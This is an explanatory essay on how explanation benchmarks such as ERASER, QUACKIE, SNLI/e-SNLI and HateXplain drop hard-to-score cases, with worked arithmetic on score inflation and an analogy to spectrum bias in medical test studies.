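# How explanation benchmarks leave out the cases that are hard to explain

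## What explanation benchmarks measure and how leaving cases out changes the score

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set automatically during training. Nobody writes down the rules such a system follows, so when it turns down a loan application or flags a shadow on a lung scan, no written rule explains why. Researchers have developed methods that produce explanations, meaning accounts of why a model gave a particular output. They call this work explainable AI or interpretability.

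Explanations take several forms. A highlight marks the words in a text that mattered most to the model's output, and a heatmap does the same for regions of an image. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. A feature description is a short phrase, such as "names of French cities", for the concept that a direction or unit in the model's internal activity seems to represent. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and many readers treat it as an explanation of that answer.

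An explanation benchmark is a fixed set of cases and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare explanation methods. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations automatically and sorted their measures into 41 groups. Researchers have given much less attention to the set of cases. They choose the cases before computing any scores, and tend to leave out the ones that are awkward to score. If a method also does worse on those cases, its published score is too high for anyone who plans to use it on every case.

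### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

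They also describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So an experiment in which people do better with explanations than without them may be good evidence that the explanations are useful but no evidence that they are faithful.

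Looking at an explanation also does not show whether it is correct. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights a patch of sky. The model may have relied on the sky, in which case the heatmap has exposed a flaw in the model, or it may have relied on the bird, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart. A heatmap that highlights the bird is just as ambiguous. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, is motivated by a similar concern that, without the right controls, an evaluation can give a high score to a plausible explanation that does not help anyone predict what the model will do.

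### Why a reference answer pushes hard cases out

To score an explanation, a researcher needs a reference answer to compare it with. For most AI benchmarks, reference answers are easy to get, because people already know them or can check them, as with the capital of Peru or a sum. For an explanation, the reference answer would be a description of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation method is supposed to discover. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

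Taking a vote among explanation methods does not help much. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) note that methods for finding the "important" parts of an input often give very different answers, and conclude that they cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of measurement can decide whether an explanation counts as faithful, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model.

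Benchmark builders therefore work with substitutes, and each substitute suits some cases better than others:

- They ask people to mark a rationale, the part of an input that is the evidence for its label. This works only if there is an agreed label and a passage to mark.
- They delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Deletion can leave an input unlike anything the model met in training, so a change in output may come from the oddness of the input.
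- They train a known habit into a model and see whether a method finds it. The reference answer is then about as good as it gets, but only for habits that somebody thought to implant.
- They check whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on other inputs. *Pando* scores methods this way, by how much they improve on predictions from the model's outward behaviour alone.

Prediction is probably the closest of these to what an auditor wants, and it still leaves cases out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' own explanations help predict their behaviour. Its measure cannot handle explanations that express uncertainty. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma but left open whether the choice was arbitrary. To check that, the experimenters would have needed to give the model the altered dilemma many times and see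 whether its answers varied. The protocol does not include this step.

Expert analyses are another possible reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) looks at AI systems that carry out interpretability research. Evaluators often test these systems by asking them to reproduce published findings, which can be subjective or incomplete. The paper also warns that a system may have memorised the earlier analysis. Using only the few analyses that everybody accepts could increase this risk, because they are also likely to be the most written about.

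Researchers usually throw out doubtful cases to keep noise out of the result, because a score against a wrong reference answer is worse than no score. But the property that makes a case hard to score often makes it hard to explain too. If annotators cannot agree on a label, the text probably contains evidence for more than one label, and the model may have weighed it in a complicated way. A long document has more places where the decisive sentence could be. When the model is wrong, the evidence a person would have looked for is less likely to be what drove the output.

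### The exclusion rules

An exclusion rule is any step, stated or not, that removes cases before scoring. Coverage is the share of the cases of interest that remains. Seven rules account for most of the exclusions in the benchmarks discussed below.

| Rule | What researchers leave out | The usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Cases whose label has no supporting passage, such as the "not enough information" claims in the text benchmark ERASER | There is nothing to highlight |
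| Annotator agreement | Items that annotators labelled differently | No single right answer |
| Input length | Long texts | Computing cost, or a limit on what the model can read |
| Model correctness | Cases the model got wrong, as in much work on circuits | The aim is to explain how the model succeeds |
| Measured influence | Cases where a cue or an edit did not change the output | No visible effect to explain |
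| Feature frequency | Features that are rarely active | Too few examples to describe them or test the description |
| Clean behaviour | Models or records in which the behaviour is faint, mixed or intermittent | Nobody can say whether the method found it |

A benchmark can apply several exclusion rules in a row. If three rules each keep 80% of cases and act independently, about half the cases remain. Exclusion rules may also go unreported, as when a researcher picks a tidy example for a figure or drops a behaviour after a week because they could not make sense of it.

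### How much a score can move

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the coverage, m1 the mean score on the cases researchers kept and m0 the mean score on the cases they dropped. The mean over all the cases of interest is then a weighted average:

m = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

Inflation is the score on the kept cases minus the score on all of them. Subtracting m from m1 gives

inflation = m1 − m = (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)

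Inflation is the share of cases dropped, multiplied by the method's score on the kept cases minus its score on the dropped ones. A benchmark that drops 2% of its cases cannot inflate a score by more than two points, however badly the method does on them. One that drops half its cases has no inflation if the method does equally well on both halves. If the dropped cases are easier, inflation is negative and the published score is too low. This happens, for instance, when a builder removes trivial items to make a test more demanding.

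In most benchmarks p is known, or a reader can work it out, and m1 is the headline result. The missing number is m0. Something still follows without it. If scores run from 0 to 1, then m0 lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and putting those two extremes into the formula gives

p × m1 ≤ m ≤ p × m1 + (1 − p)

The upper and lower bounds differ by 1 − p, the share of missing cases. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people do not answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he calls the approach agnostic because it assumes nothing about why the data are missing.

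Anyone who quotes m1 as the score for all cases assumes that m0 equals m1. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It seems even less credible here, since researchers drop cases because of features, such as disagreement, length or error, that plausibly affect how well an explanation works.

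To see how large the effect can get, suppose a benchmark's builders start with 1,000 cases of interest, keep 600, and compare two explanation methods.

| | 600 kept cases | 400 dropped cases | All 1,000 | Inflation | Bounds from the kept cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 40% | 70% | 20 points | 54% to 94% |
| Method B | 85% | 65% | 77% | 8 points | 51% to 91% |

Method A gets 540 of the kept cases and 160 of the dropped ones right, for a total of 700. Method B gets 510 and 260, for a total of 770. The benchmark would put A ahead by five points, but B is ahead by seven on the full set. A reader who saw only the kept cases could not have known this, because the ranges of possible full-set scores for the two methods overlap almost entirely. A five-point lead on the kept cases guarantees a lead on all cases only if the benchmark keeps more than roughly 95% of them, since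 below that the dropped cases could reverse the order.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the bounds. With 600 cases and a score of 90%, sampling error is about two and a half points either way, and a benchmark ten times the size would reduce it to less than one point. But the bounds would still be 40 points apart, because the larger benchmark would drop 4,000 cases instead of 400.

The mix of cases in real use can also differ from the mix the builders began with, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 80% of the cases an auditor meets are of the kind the benchmark dropped. Method A then scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, which is 50%, and Method B scores 69%. Method A's 50% is below the lower bound of 54% in the table because the bounds apply only to the original 1,000 cases and their 60/40 split. With the auditor's mix, the kept cases alone would only have shown that Method A's score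 is between 18% and 98%.

Some exclusion rules change what the average score means, as well as its value. Input length is fixed before the model does anything, but correctness results from what the model did, so it may be the very thing an explanation is meant to reveal. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for the bias that arises when evaluators score only the cases a model answered correctly. Scoring each reasoning step accurately does not remove this bias, because it comes from the choice of sample. The paper relates the problem to collider bias, the false association that appears when a researcher selects cases on something that two other factors both influence. A model can reach a right answer through the reasoning it wrote down or through a shortcut it did not mention. If evaluators look only at right answers,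 the two routes will look related even if they are not.

A dropped case can have a true score even if annotators cannot agree what the sentence means, because a faithful explanation describes how the model produced its output, whether or not anyone agrees that the output was right. Annotator disagreement is therefore not a reason to reject the bounds. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a method should explain incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and that tests relying on human-provided labels end up measuring plausibility again. Bordt and colleagues give a stronger objection, which is that if "important" has several meanings, then m0 has several values. But the same is true of m1, which papers still report as their headline score.

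### What a score on the kept cases supports

"Method A finds the right evidence in 90% of short texts on which all annotators agreed" is a good claim because it includes both the result and the kind of text it applies to. "Method A finds the right evidence 90% of the time" leaves out the kind of text and so goes well beyond the data. Qualifications like this tend to appear in a paper's methods section but not in its abstract.

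There is a reasonable case for claiming only that a method is faithful on certain inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is always an approximation that leaves out some of what the model did, so a critic who looks for an input where the two disagree will find one. They conclude that asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, is a waste of effort, and that it is better to ask how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. On this view, a written exclusion rule shows which inputs the method has been checked on.

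Manski criticizes a similar habit in economics. When researchers cannot get a credible estimate for the population that matters to a policy, they often report one for a smaller population instead. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, rather than where he dropped them, because the light is better there. The estimate may be sound, but it is not for the population the policymaker asked about.

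How an explanation benchmark should be described depends partly on whether the person using the method can tell if the benchmark's rule would have excluded a new case. If the rule excludes long inputs, an auditor can count the words and set long documents aside for some other treatment. If it excludes cases where annotators disagreed, the auditor would have to hire annotators for every new case, which is possible but expensive. If it excludes cases the model got wrong, the auditor often can't apply it, because they don't know which outputs are wrong, and finding out may be the reason for the audit. A 90% score on correctly answered cases then accurately describes a group of cases that nobody can pick out in advance. The problem is likely to be worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, because one record can contain both correct and incorrect steps.

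### Diagnostic tests and clear-cut patients

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades ago and have measured it. Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. To estimate both, researchers need people whose true condition they know, and the easiest to find are those who are obviously ill or obviously well.

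Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had turned out to be worthless after an enthusiastic start. One of the two main problems they found was the choice of patients. Unless a study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease, the test can look falsely good both at confirming the disease and at ruling it out. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that in the first study, 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer had raised CEA, and healthy people had much lower levels. When later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other gut disorders that a doctor might confuse with cancer, they write,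 accuracy "plummeted", and doctors gave up using CEA for diagnosis and screening.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of 184 accuracy studies in which designs that recruit patients and healthy controls separately overstated performance about threefold, compared with designs that recruit everyone from one population. Performance here is measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Tripling this ratio changes sensitivity and specificity by much less than a factor of three. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16, and tripling that corresponds to about 87% on both, which is still enough to change which of two tests looks better.

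The difference can be larger for the person reading a test result than those percentages suggest. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another study uses the same test in the general population and reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms has a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% of the time based on the second's.

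Many studies still leave out hard cases, even though the problem is known. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, covered 57 studies that recruited cases and controls separately and 18 that did not. The reviewers rated all 57 at high risk of bias in patient selection, because this design leaves out everyone who is "difficult to diagnose".

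Medicine has an advantage over research on explanations because a serious disease usually becomes apparent eventually. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study that used this fact when testing lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, against angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. Doctors were reluctant to perform angiography on patients with reassuring scans, so 150 of those patients had no usable angiogram and would normally have been left out of the results. The investigators followed them for a year without treatment. None developed a clot that needed treatment, so all 150 could count as clear.

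Adding back the hard-to-verify patients raised the share of patients without a clot who had a reassuring scan from 52% (249 of 480) to 63% (399 of 630). Leaving them out had made the test look 11 points worse on this measure. The count still excluded another 50 patients, who had more worrying scans and also lacked a usable angiogram.

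## ERASER and the deleted "not enough information" claims

No amount of follow-up will reveal why a model called a film review positive, so builders of text benchmarks often rely on rationales marked by people. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets with such rationales into one format and added scoring rules, so researchers could compare explanation methods on the same data.

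ERASER dates from the time of BERT, an early language model that could read only 512 tokens at once (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). ERASER's baseline results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still used several of its datasets and both of its faithfulness scores in 2026. The last column below shows how well annotators agreed on which words to mark, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

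| Dataset | What the model decides | Average tokens | Instances | Agreement (documents compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | 9,889 | not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 10,661 | 0.62 (199) |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 2,000 | 0.71 (96) |
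| FEVER | Whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 110,190 | 0.85 (24) |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is correct | 303 | 32,091 | 0.73 (99) |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 | 10,917 | 0.62 (100) |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 568,939 | 0.74 (9,807) |

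### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some of ERASER's scores measure how far a method's highlights overlap with the passages that annotators marked, which is a test of plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and record the model's confidence in its original answer:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

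A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model became less confident when the highlighted words were removed. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is good because it means the model had nearly the same confidence when given only the highlighted words.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and an explanation method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words, the model is 72% confident, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, which is good. If the model is still 70% confident when those words are removed, leaving "a witty movie", comprehensiveness is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, which is poor. The highlighted words were enough for the answer, but so was "witty", which the method left out.

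Many methods score the importance of every word instead of selecting a few. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. Neither formula uses human rationales.

### What the preprocessing removed

An appendix to the ERASER paper describes how each dataset was prepared. MultiRC, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI needed little processing. DeYoung and colleagues deleted any Evidence Inference question whose evidence had no recorded position in the article. They also deleted CoS-E questions that had no rationale, or whose rationale they could not automatically match to the text.

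BoolQ's creators had not kept the Wikipedia articles they used, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the passage closest to each original. They removed the item if the best match scored below 90 on a measure of text similarity. This rule probably has little effect on the scores, since there is no obvious reason why a passage that Wikipedia's editors later rewrote should be harder to explain. The CoS-E rule is more worrying, since an annotator may mark nothing because no word in the question points to the answer. The paper does not report how many items any of these three rules removed.

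FEVER lost far more. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write short claims based on Wikipedia sentences and alter many of them. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and recorded the sentences used as evidence for the first two labels. At this stage, Thorne and colleagues themselves excluded 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous.

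DeYoung and colleagues went on to delete the whole "not enough info" class and every claim with support in more than one document. An example of a multi-document claim in the FEVER paper is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. Claims that need several sentences from the same page could stay.

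The effect on FEVER's size can be worked out from published counts. The dataset has 185,445 claims, but competition organisers held back 19,998 of them as a blind test set, which ERASER does not use. The other 165,447 are in the training and development sets, whose sizes come from the FEVER paper and *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) respectively.

| | Claims | Share |
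|---|---|---|
| Training and development claims in FEVER | 165,447 | 100% |
| Deleted as "not enough info" | 42,305 | 25.6% |
| Supported or refuted, but absent from ERASER | 12,952 | 7.8% |
| Left in ERASER | 110,190 | 66.6% |

ERASER kept about two thirds of the available claims, and roughly three quarters of those it left out were "not enough information" claims. Most of the other 12,952 probably had evidence in several documents, though cleaning may have removed some too. Thorne and colleagues report that 12.15% of claims had evidence from several pages. If they meant 12.15% of the supported and refuted claims, that would be about 15,000, which is close to but more than 12,952.

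ERASER keeps a smaller share of the claims in the data that researchers use for scoring. Its validation and test sets both come from the competition's development set, and together they keep 12,233 of that set's 19,998 claims, or 61%. The competition's organisers had balanced the development set so that exactly a third of its claims were "not enough info", compared with about a quarter of the training set.

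### When there is nothing to highlight

Thorne and colleagues reserved "not enough info" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute, so annotators had no sentence to mark. Other researchers have dropped the class for the same reason. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021), a paper on systems that rewrite false claims, leaves it out of training because there is "no labeled evidence to make corrections from". The FEVER competition kept the class but did not require evidence for it, so a system that answered "not enough info" to every claim would have scored 33.33%.

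But something still causes a model to give this answer. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", even though Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. One model might give the same answer because it took dual citizenship into account. Another might have missed the sentence about Colombia, and a third might have learned to answer "not enough info" whenever a claim mentions a nationality. All three would get this claim right, but an auditor would trust only the first on other claims.

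ERASER's faithfulness scores could not distinguish these models. Suppose a model is 90% confident in "not enough info", and a method highlights the sentence about Colombia. Without that sentence the model has even less evidence, so its confidence might rise to 92%, for a comprehensiveness of −0.02. If the method highlights an irrelevant sentence about one of her albums, the model would be about 92% confident given that sentence alone, for a near-perfect sufficiency. Almost any highlight would score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, because removing text does not normally supply missing evidence.

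A highlight can still partly explain a "not enough information" label. e-SNLI keeps its "neutral" pairs, where neither sentence establishes whether the other is true, because its annotators marked words in the sentence being judged. For the Shakira claim, annotators could similarly mark "Canadian" as the part that lacks support. Evidence Inference has a similar-sounding label for trials that found no significant effect, but those trial reports state the finding outright, so annotators can mark the passage that states it.

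DeYoung and colleagues have a good defence for leaving these claims out. They say in the body of the paper that they use only supported and refuted claims, they list their other deletions in the appendix, and anyone who wants the missing claims can get them from FEVER. They also could not have measured agreement with human rationales that do not exist. This defence is weaker for the faithfulness scores, which need no human rationale. A better reason to leave the class out of those scores is that they stop working on it, which the paper does not discuss. ERASER's results on FEVER therefore apply to a fact-checker that must choose between true and false, and do not show how well anyone can explain one that can also answer "not enough information".

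### Long inputs are rare and expensive

ERASER includes long documents, such as the articles in Evidence Inference, which are about 300 times as long as the average e-SNLI input. But long inputs are rare. Evidence Inference and BoolQ together make up 2.8% of the benchmark's instances, while e-SNLI alone makes up 76%. This imbalance matters less because DeYoung and colleagues report results for each dataset separately.

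It is less clear whether people find long texts harder to annotate. BoolQ has the lowest agreement in the table, at 0.618, but agreement for CoS-E is almost the same, at 0.619, and CoS-E inputs average 28 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. The BoolQ figure also comes from documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens, less than half the dataset's average length, and agreement on longer ones could be lower. Nobody measured agreement for Evidence Inference. Medical professionals marked all the evidence in 125 articles, with one person per article, and DeYoung and colleagues expected that experts would agree.

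Time and money are the clearer obstacle. Annotators took about 5 minutes to mark all the evidence in a film review, 21 minutes for a BoolQ document and 31 minutes for a trial report, and each trial report cost about $13. Long texts therefore have fewer reference answers, and those answers are less well checked.

The explanation methods also did badly on these two datasets. The best comprehensiveness score was 0.046 on Evidence Inference and 0.028 on BoolQ, compared with 0.19 to 0.44 on the other five. But DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on such long texts, so they used a simpler network, which did poorly on both tasks. The low scores may reflect the long documents, the weak model or both.

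### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness can rise sharply while the explanations stay the same. A text with words cut out looks odd, so they trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, the highlighted words alone, or the remainder without the highlights. Original texts went to the original model as usual. For highlighted words alone, the system output full confidence in the original answer, and for a remainder it output zero confidence in that answer.

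On FEVER, this manipulation raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.91 and barely changed the model's accuracy on the original claims. (LIME estimates each word's importance by repeatedly removing random words.) The manipulation also raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.04 to 0.91, so random highlights then scored as well as LIME's explanations.

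The experiment shows how far ERASER scores can depend on a model's reaction to damaged text. It does not show that ordinary scores are this far off, and an honest researcher would not build such a system. But Basu and Chakraborty found signs of the same problem in models that nobody had tampered with. They compare each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same size. The highlight of "gorgeous" and "seductive" beats 92% of them when they delete the other words, but only 68% when they replace the other words with words from other texts.

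The choice between deletion and replacement sometimes reverses the result. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, highlights based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words) beat 86.4% of random highlights under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. In a separate comparison on step-by-step reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty's test and an ERASER-style comprehensiveness score disagreed in 53 cases. In 49 of them, the ERASER-style score was favourable and the comparison with random text was not. That count depends partly on a pass mark of 0.5 that Basu and Chakraborty chose. DeYoung and colleagues set no pass mark and printed scores for random highlights next to their own results.

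This is probably a more serious problem for the faithfulness scores than the missing claims are. Restoring the "not enough info" class would not help much if the score on the remaining claims is unreliable.

### QUACKIE and evidence known in advance

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid human rationales by using a task that itself determines the right explanation. It uses SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that don't always contain the answer. The model decides only whether the passage contains an answer. If it correctly says yes, the sentence with the answer should be the most important one, and an explanation method scores by picking out that sentence.

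Rychener and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences. Removing the answer sentence lowered one model's average confidence by 0.70, while removing everything else lowered it by 0.04. This supports their reference answers well, although it relies on the same kind of deletion that Hsia and colleagues criticise.

The results also differ from ERASER's. For the same model on SQuAD 2.0, a simple gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, found the right sentence 91% of the time, compared with 70% for LIME and 25% for random choice. In ERASER, LIME had beaten the gradient method on comprehensiveness in five of the seven datasets and nearly tied with it on BoolQ. Part of the reversal may be because Rychener and colleagues ran LIME with 100 samples per text instead of its default of 5,000 to reduce computation.

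Yet QUACKIE has the same gap as ERASER. Rychener and colleagues score only the cases where the passage contains an answer and the model recognises that it does. They leave out passages without an answer, because no sentence can serve as the reference, and inputs longer than 512 tokens. On a set of questions about Reddit posts, all of which had answers, one of their two models recognised only 56% as answerable. The gradient method's 85% on that set therefore does not cover the 44% of questions that the model missed.

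### The missing answer in recent work

Recent researchers have mostly examined ERASER's scores, not its choice of cases. Basu and Chakraborty use e-SNLI but not FEVER, and they criticize the lack of statistical tests and the reliance on deletion. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies both faithfulness scores to explanations in different languages. It warns that a passage can be enough to justify an answer without being necessary, since the model may have used other cues.

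*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates highlights with a FEVER claim whose key words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". This seems to be the riots claim from the FEVER paper, which ERASER's rule against multiple documents would have removed. The thesis also has a chapter on using written sentences to explain where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. Unlike highlights, sentences can describe missing evidence.

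*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what the deleted class would change. It studies programs that shorten a document to save space. From each of 200 documents in ERASER's version of FEVER, the researchers kept the quarter of the sentences that a language model judged most necessary for checking one claim. They then had the model check other claims against the shortened text, and compared the results with those from documents shortened by deleting sentences at random.

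When the model could only accept or reject a claim, careful selection beat random deletion by 17.2 points. When Yao and colleagues added "not enough info" as a possible answer, selection recovered the original label 25.2 points more often than random deletion. But under that measure, "supported" counts as correct even when the supporting sentence is gone. When they instead counted "not enough info" as correct for claims whose evidence was gone, selection did 1.0 point worse than random deletion, a difference within the margin of error.

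Yao and colleagues tested ways of choosing which sentences to keep, not explanation methods, but this is much like choosing which sentences to highlight. An apparently large advantage vanished once the "not enough info" answer counted. They created their "not enough info" cases by deleting evidence, so these may differ from the claims that ERASER removed. They also warn that someone who reads only the output may mistake a claim whose evidence a program deleted for one that never had any.

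Their procedure could also be useful for explanation benchmarks. In another test, they gave the model two shortened texts of equal length for each claim, one with the evidence and one without, and accuracy was 50 points higher with the evidence. The person who builds such a pair knows which sentence is missing, so a benchmark could use these pairs to check whether an explanation of "not enough info" correctly describes what the text lacks.

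## SNLI, HateXplain and the items annotators disagreed on

People can disagree on a text's label even when the text contains plenty of evidence, because they read the evidence differently. Benchmark builders usually settle these cases with a vote. They treat the winning label as the correct answer, or gold label, and drop items with no winner. They also discard the losing labels on the items they keep, which affects far more of the data.

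### How the votes work

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, the 570,152 sentence pairs to which e-SNLI later added explanations, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three sentences (hypotheses): one that is definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (contradiction). Four more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets. A label became the gold label if at least three of the five people, including the hypothesis's writer, chose it.

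| Votes | Share of validated pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% | Kept |
| Three or four agree | 39.7% | Kept with the majority label |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% | Released without a gold label, left out of training and evaluation |

The undecided pairs are too few to change a score much. ERASER's copy of e-SNLI has 1,213 fewer pairs than SNLI, and dropping the undecided pairs probably accounts for most of the difference, since 2% of the validated pairs is about 1,140. More is lost in the middle row, where one or two people in five chose another label but a benchmark user sees only the majority label. The nine tenths of SNLI that weren't validated have only their author's label, so nobody knows how often people would disagree about them.

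MNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, has the same voting rule. Its paper, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), advises against using the undecided pairs in standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of large language models, still leaves out the undecided pairs from both collections.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for explaining hate speech detection. Three people labeled each of its 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, and any label chosen by at least two of them became the post's label.

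| Majority label | Posts | Share | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5,935 | 29.5% | Yes |
| Offensive | 5,480 | 27.2% | Yes |
| Normal | 7,814 | 38.8% | No |
| None (three different labels) | 919 | 4.6% | Left out of the analysis |

Each of the 919 undecided posts got one vote for each label, so two out of three annotators judged it offensive or hateful. If annotators had only had to judge whether a post was acceptable, all 919 would have had a majority. So whether an item counts as disputed can depend on how finely the builders divide the labels.

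HateXplain's normal posts have no human highlights because, as with FEVER's "not enough info" claims, there seemed to be nothing to highlight. Comparisons with human highlights can therefore cover at most 57% of the posts. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a similar gap, since its annotators mark every word of a non-hateful post as irrelevant. An auditor who wants to know why a system let a threatening post through needs an explanation of a "normal" prediction, and neither benchmark has a reference to compare that explanation with.

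*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) cuts HateXplain further by dropping the offensive class from its main version, because that class and its rationales are hard to separate from hate speech. It also tests a version with every class. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed most often on offensive posts, with split votes on 67.9% of them in the test set, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones.

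### e-SNLI's highlighting rules

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, gave annotators both sentences and the gold label. Annotators highlighted the words they considered essential to that label, then wrote an explanation using them. The form had different rules for each label:

- For entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
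- For neutral, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), says neutral pairs often confused annotators, who tended to look for details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis instead of the other way round. The restriction may well have helped, since neutral pairs had the lowest error rate when Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 written explanations. The rate was 7% for neutral pairs, 9% for contradictions and 20% for entailments.

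But the form also limited which words annotators could highlight. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis says a young mother is playing with her daughter. The annotator's explanation was "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." All four nouns matter to this explanation, but the annotator could highlight only "daughter" and "mother". A method that highlighted all four would have a precision of 50%, because two of them could not appear in the reference.

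### One pair, two explanations

Bowman and colleagues give an example of a pair with two defensible labels. The premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". Under e-SNLI's rules, the two readings might lead to these annotations:

| Reading | Label | Highlight | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences describe the same sinking | Contradiction | "Pacific" in the premise, "Atlantic" in the hypothesis | One boat cannot sink in two oceans |
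| The sentences may describe different boats | Neutral | "A boat" in the hypothesis | Another boat may have sunk in the Atlantic |

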